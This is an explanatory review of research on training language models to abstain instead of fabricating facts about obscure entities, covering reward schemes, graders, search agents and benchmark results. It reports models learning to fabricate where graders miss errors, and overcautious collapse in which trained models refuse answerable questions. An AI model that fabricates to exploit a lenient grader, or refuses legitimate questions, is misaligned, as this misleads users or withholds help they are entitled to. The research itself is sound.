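Because groups with equal rewards waste computing time, developers often filter them out. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates answers to extra prompts so that it can replace these groups. Olmo 3's training does something similar. Koyluoglu describes several other methods that favour questions the model answers correctly about half the time. MobileRL, a method for training models to operate phones, lowers the priority of a task that has returned only zero rewards in two passes through the data and eventually removes it.

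Some prompts are removed before training begins. For the chat prompts taken from Tülu 3's data, Olmo's developers had a seven-billion-parameter model answer each prompt eight times and scored the answers' word overlap (F1) with a reference answer. They removed prompts with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.8, partly to exclude questions that were too difficult. This filter would probably remove a question about a minor sculptor's birthplace if the model answered it correctly only 2% of the time.

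Some filters don't reduce the share of prompts about rare facts. One used for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model removed only easy prompts, which the model got right more than 62.5% of the time. This would increase the share of hard questions, though the training procedure later discarded any group of answers that contained no correct one.

Filtering out impossible questions makes more sense for maths than for facts. A model that cannot solve a maths problem today may learn the technique from other problems, so Koyluoglu's method retests hard questions from time to time. Practice may also help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it cannot supply a fact that was never in the training text. The model should abstain when asked about such a fact, and a filter that removes questions with no correct rollouts removes many of the best opportunities to teach this.

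Under right-or-wrong grading, these filters do little harm, because the model would have learned nothing from the discarded groups. They may even prevent some harm, since Atmakuru and Goyal found that rewarding a lucky answer to a hard question could make a model memorise false statements from its reasoning. The filters become a problem when a developer rewards abstention but still selects questions by how often the model answers them correctly.

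### Graders who do not know the answer

When a question comes with a reference answer, as in TriviaQA, the grader only needs to compare the model's reply with that answer. Ordinary chat prompts usually don't have one. For open-ended chat, Olmo's developers had Qwen3 32B score each reply's overall quality from 0 to 1 without a reference answer.

*Olmo 3* reports that Qwen3 32B answered only 31% of PopQA questions correctly. When grading replies, it would probably miss many false statements about the less popular entities in that set, especially since its reasoning mode was turned off. However, judging an answer can be easier than producing one. GPT-4o, for example, often recognised the correct author list for an obscure paper when it could not produce the list unaided.

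A grader that is less accurate on obscure subjects than on famous ones could reward fabrication on the obscure ones and abstention on the famous ones. Suppose it gives 1 point to an answer it accepts, 0 to an answer it rejects and 0.3 to an abstention. If it catches 90% of false answers about famous people, an invented answer earns 0.1 points on average, so abstaining scores higher. If it catches only 20% of false answers about obscure people, an invented answer earns 0.8 points on average. More training on obscure people would then reinforce fabrication.

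Human raters face the same difficulty unless they have time to look things up. Buhl and colleagues distinguish random errors in human judgement, which should largely cancel out over training, from systematic ones, which will not. A tendency to believe any confident, detailed answer about an unfamiliar subject is a systematic error.

Giving graders access to web search should help, but probably least for the rarest entities, because there is little to find about them. It also costs more, particularly when a long chain of reasoning has many statements to check. Atmakuru and Goyal add that it is unclear how to grade a false statement that the model later retracts, because penalising every such statement might discourage useful exploration.

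The best evidence on how accurately graders judge obscure facts would be a comparison of their accuracy at different levels of popularity. Zhao and colleagues came close to providing this. They used an automatic checker on both well-known and obscure entities and reviewed a sample of its decisions by hand, but they did not report its mistakes separately for the obscure ones.

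## Can training or web search reduce fabrication about rare entities?

Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing never scores worse than declining to answer. Developers can change this by deducting points for wrong answers, and the size of the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect this score from giving it:

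p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) simplifies this to p − t, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, its expected score is −0.2 points and it should abstain. For a guess at a stranger's birthday, the expected score is about −2.99 points.

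The best threshold depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

### Telling the model how errors count

Most test questions do not include the scoring rule for errors. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put this rule in the question. In one version, a wrong answer loses a point, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. In another, only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The researchers want developers to add these rubrics to the main benchmarks, because separate tests of hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

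To show how scoring affects developers' choices, they gave four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without a check. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives results without a stated rubric, as percentages of all questions. The wrong-answer rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
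|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who compares versions by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. (With no penalty, the model used the check to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

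Telling the models the scoring rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when it was not told the rule and 0.18 when it was. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points they still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

This experiment changed only the prompts, and users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. To make a model cautious by default, developers have to train it.

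### Training with three outcomes

Meta used an early form of abstention training for Llama 3 in 2024. Its developers took passages from the pretraining text, had the model write factual questions about them, and sampled several answers to each. When the answers were informative but consistently wrong, they trained the model to decline. Questions drawn from pretraining text can cover much rarer facts than a trivia set. This may be one reason Llama 3.1 405B refused so many of the *HalluLens* questions, although nobody has isolated the effect.

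More recent methods build abstention into the reinforcement learning reward. *TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. In the minor sculptor example, there were one correct rollout, four wrong ones and three abstentions. Under right-or-wrong grading, wrong answers and abstentions had the same advantage, about −0.4. With three rewards, the correct answer has an advantage of about +2.0, each abstention +0.5 and each wrong answer −0.9, so training favours abstaining over guessing wrongly.

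In the *TruthRL* experiments, right-or-wrong rewards quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward preserved it. Abstention became less common in groups that contained a correct answer, which suggests the model was learning to distinguish questions it could answer from those it could not.

### The abstention trap

Rewarding abstention can also make a model stop answering. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with the same three-level reward, abstentions rose quickly early in training and correct answers fell. In the worst case, with batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All its rollouts then received the same reward, so it got no further training signal and could not recover.

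They call this the abstention trap. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, and in those groups abstaining always scores above average. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards abstaining before it has learned to recall the facts it has stored.

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other rollouts in the group. An abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one rollout is correct, and +1 if none is. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use plain right-or-wrong rewards, so that the model keeps trying to answer. In the second, every question uses the new reward. When Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

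The table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order. All the training used Natural Questions. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39 / 6 / 55 | 72 / 1 / 27 | 56 / 0 / 44 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56 / 0 / 44 | 77 / 0 / 23 | 66 / 0 / 34 |
| Three-level reward | 35 / 54 / 12 | 61 / 32 / 6 | 39 / 57 / 4 |
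| KARL | 43 / 41 / 17 | 68 / 24 / 9 | 58 / 33 / 10 |

KARL cut wrong answers on Natural Questions from 55% to 17% and slightly raised the number of correct ones. It is the best method in the table if a correct answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one. If a wrong answer subtracts three points, the three-level reward does better on Natural Questions, scoring about 0 per hundred questions compared with −7 for KARL.

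KARL allows more guessing because it counts abstention as a mistake if even one rollout happens to be correct. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, about 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. KARL would therefore often penalize abstaining on such a question, even though abstaining would be the better reply under almost any sensible penalty for wrong answers. This problem nearly disappears for facts that the model almost never gets right, such as a stranger's birthday.

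### Why a sensible reward can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain the collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If a model answers a question with probability a, the reward's influence on the decision to answer is proportional to a × (1 − a). This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets hardly any signal to start again.

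Che and colleagues prove that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which might be expected to pull the model back, is multiplied by the same shrinking factor, so both forces weaken together. The training curve can hide the problem because, if the model starts with a negative average score, abstaining more raises that score towards zero, which looks like improvement.

Their proof requires that answering every question loses points on average, and that the model uses a shared measure of confidence to decide which questions to answer. If the model could decide about each question separately, it would learn the right threshold. With a shared measure, training on questions it should decline also makes it more likely to decline questions it could answer. An ordinary language model does not meet all the conditions of the extended proof, but in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter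 model, the penalty led the model, within ten training steps, to stop answering questions it could still solve.

GRPO can also override the intended confidence threshold for answering. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's normalized reward is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Once answers become this rare, a rule designed for a 75% threshold trains the model as if the threshold were 50%.

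Che and colleagues suggest having the model always answer during training and state how likely it is to be right. The training rewards correct answers and scores the stated probability c as 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time gets its best average score by stating 30%. The developer sets a threshold only after training, and the system withholds answers whose stated probability is below it. In their tests, this improved both accuracy and calibration, and the system answered more questions.

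The reward for abstention has to suit the model as well. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical exam questions, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2. The last two columns give the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

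| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 0 / 51 | 61 / 0 / 39 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 7 / 46 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 78 / 6 | 56 / 16 / 27 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48 / 41 / 10 |

Neither model abstained in the first row because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. In the last row, Granite refused every question, while Qwen still answered more than half. The collapse is clear, but the test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

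Jha and colleagues wanted Granite to abstain more often on open-ended maths problems, so they first fine-tuned it on medical questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of them. After further training, Granite answered 35% of the maths problems correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 39%. Without any of this training, it answered 46% correctly and 54% wrongly.

### Does caution carry over to rare entities?

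Training prompts seldom concern rare facts, but this matters much less if caution learned on ordinary questions carries over to rare ones. The KARL results are encouraging, since the model trained only on Natural Questions, yet its wrong answers on biomedical questions fell from 44% to 10% and its correct answers rose slightly. Ferrando and colleagues found that the same internal features marked unfamiliar players, films, cities and songs, which gives a reason to expect this carryover.

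But none of the test sets used by Gao and colleagues focuses on rare entities. TriviaQA is easier than Natural Questions, and BioASQ differs mainly in subject. Their fourth set, ARC-Challenge, has multiple-choice science questions. The results show that caution can carry over to a new subject or format, but not whether it carries over from popular entities to obscure ones.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of question. Its method starts with the three-level reward, then adjusts the value of each abstention according to how often the other rollouts were right. For the minor sculptor, one attempted answer in five was correct, so the adjustment is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which raises the value of each abstention from about 0.5 to 1.1. If four of the five had been correct, the adjustment would have been −0.6.

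Pan and colleagues trained models on just 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, missing context or no known answer. A model should decline most of these no matter how much it knows, whereas a question about a rare entity usually has an answer that the model doesn't know. TIAR's gains over the three-level reward were also small. It did better on 17 of the 31 datasets, about as many as expected by chance if the two methods were equally good, and the team ran each training only once.

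Developers could also train models on invented names, because they can make as many as they like and the right reply is always to abstain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this might not be enough. It used the same question templates to test models on invented artworks and research papers and on real but obscure ones, such as pieces by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to fabricate answers about the obscure real ones.

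Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure real items leave enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess, but not enough to get it right. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but could not recall one of his papers. Training on invented names might teach a model to abstain when a name is unfamiliar, but not when the name is familiar and the fact is missing.

A direct test would train a model to abstain, with no rare entities in the training data, then count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each level of popularity in a dataset such as PopQA. The published evaluations of KARL and TIAR do not do this, and neither do the medical and maths tests by Jha and colleagues. The collapses show that abstention spreads easily from one question to another, but it is much less certain that it spreads to the questions the model would otherwise answer wrongly.

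### The cost of needless refusals

A cautious model can withhold many useful answers. On BioASQ, Llama abstained on 57% of questions after training with the three-level reward, while the same model trained with right-or-wrong rewards answered 66% correctly. So for at least 23 of every 100 questions, the first version abstained and the second answered correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

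R-Tuning, an older method that fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to training questions it is unsure about, did much worse on ARC-Challenge. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, Llama's correct answers fell from 82% to 10%, and it abstained on 88% of the questions. Caution can also spread to reasoning problems. The three-level reward cut Llama's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of such problems, from 64% to 53%, although the training questions were all factual, while KARL kept it at 63%.

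Training a model to abstain on rare entities loses more correct answers when the model has stored more about them. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, needed reasoning to recall many of the facts it had stored. If such a model learned to abstain whenever its first attempt failed, it would lose many of those answers. Models almost never named the right authors for papers with one or two citations, so abstaining on those questions would lose very few correct answers.

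### Looking the answer up

Web search can supply a fact that the model never learned. Mallen and colleagues tested this on the PopQA question dataset in 2023 and found that retrieved text helped most with rare entities. For popular entities, it sometimes made the model get questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. They therefore set a popularity threshold for each type of question and retrieved text only for entities below it. Current assistants can choose when to search, but this requires them to detect when they lack the information they need.

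Search works very well on short questions with a documented answer. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search, close to the limit set by mistakes in the test. In the rubric experiment, GPT-5 without search scored 49%. Search also helps with biographies. GPT-5-thinking's error rate on *FActScore* is 3.7% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and 1.0% in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

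Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in 2024 with entities taken from real conversations. Among systems built on the same models, those with retrieval hallucinated only slightly less. The systems they tested are now old, but half of the entities had no Wikipedia page, so their sample is closer to the long tail than most.

Rare entities are harder to search for because less has been written about them. A search for Marie Curie's birthplace finds thousands of pages, so if one is wrong or fails to load, the model can check another. A search for a minor sculptor may find a single gallery page that does not mention a birthplace. Some facts are not online. Tests can understate this problem because researchers usually choose questions whose answers they can check against a written source.

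Web search can also fail when entities share a name. A search for Argentina's Colorado River may return pages about the better-known river of the same name, and the model can then give an answer that matches its source but describes the wrong river. Adding a country or date to the search should help.

### Search agents also guess

When a search fails, the model can still either guess or abstain. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied this with search agents, which are models that can run several searches before they answer. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions that require several facts by searching Wikipedia. When the training did not reward abstaining, the model answered 55% of questions correctly and 44% wrongly, and abstained on 1%.

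A fixed reward for abstaining caused the same kind of collapse with search as without it. When the model had not first learned from examples of good searches, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, compared with 1 for a correct answer, made it abstain 99.9% of the time. Abstaining takes a few words, whereas a correct answer can require several successful searches.

Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward separately for each question, using an estimate p of how often the model gets it right:

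reward for abstaining = 1 − pᵞ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, controls how strongly training encourages the model to keep trying. For a question the model answers correctly 30% of the time, the reward is 0.7 if γ is 1 and about 0.21 if γ is 0.2. Training also adjusts the reward if the model abstains more or less often than expected.

With γ at 0.2, the model, first trained on example searches, answered 53% of questions correctly and 28% wrongly, and abstained on 19%. Per hundred questions, it gave 16 fewer wrong answers and two fewer correct ones than the version that rarely abstained, which is an improvement under most penalties for wrong answers. Adding unanswerable questions to the training without changing the reward was much less effective. Even when they made up 30% of the training questions, the model abstained on only 2% of the test questions.

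These tests do not separate popular entities from rare ones either. Zhang and colleagues warn of a side effect that applies to rare subjects. Their method gives a higher reward for abstaining on questions the model already answers badly, so people who ask about minority cultures or other little-documented subjects may be told more often that there is not enough information.

### When the source is real but the claim is not

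Longer answers leave more room for error, even with search. *HalluHard* tests this with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside coding, the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. An automatic judge searches for each source, reads it, and counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support the claim.

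This standard is strict because a true statement fails if its citation does not support it. For coding, the judge instead counts replies that use nonexistent software packages or functions. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, or of replies for coding.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
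| Law | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medicine | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Coding | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

Search helped a great deal with research and medicine, but it made no clear difference to GPT-5.2-thinking on law or to Claude on coding. The small increases in those two cases could easily be due to chance. Both models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

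For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted made-up references separately from real ones that did not support the claim. Search reduced Claude's reference failures from 39% to 7% and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 28% to 6%. Unsupported content fell from 84% to 30% for Claude, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Search thus prevented most invented references, but many claims still had no support in the real papers cited for them.

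They give a plausible reason for the difference. Titles appear on many web pages, but the details of a paper are often only in its full text, usually a PDF that the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read. Summaries and blog posts repeat the main findings of a famous paper, but for a paper with ten citations, the PDF may be the only source. A model that finds the title but cannot read the PDF still has to guess what the paper contains.
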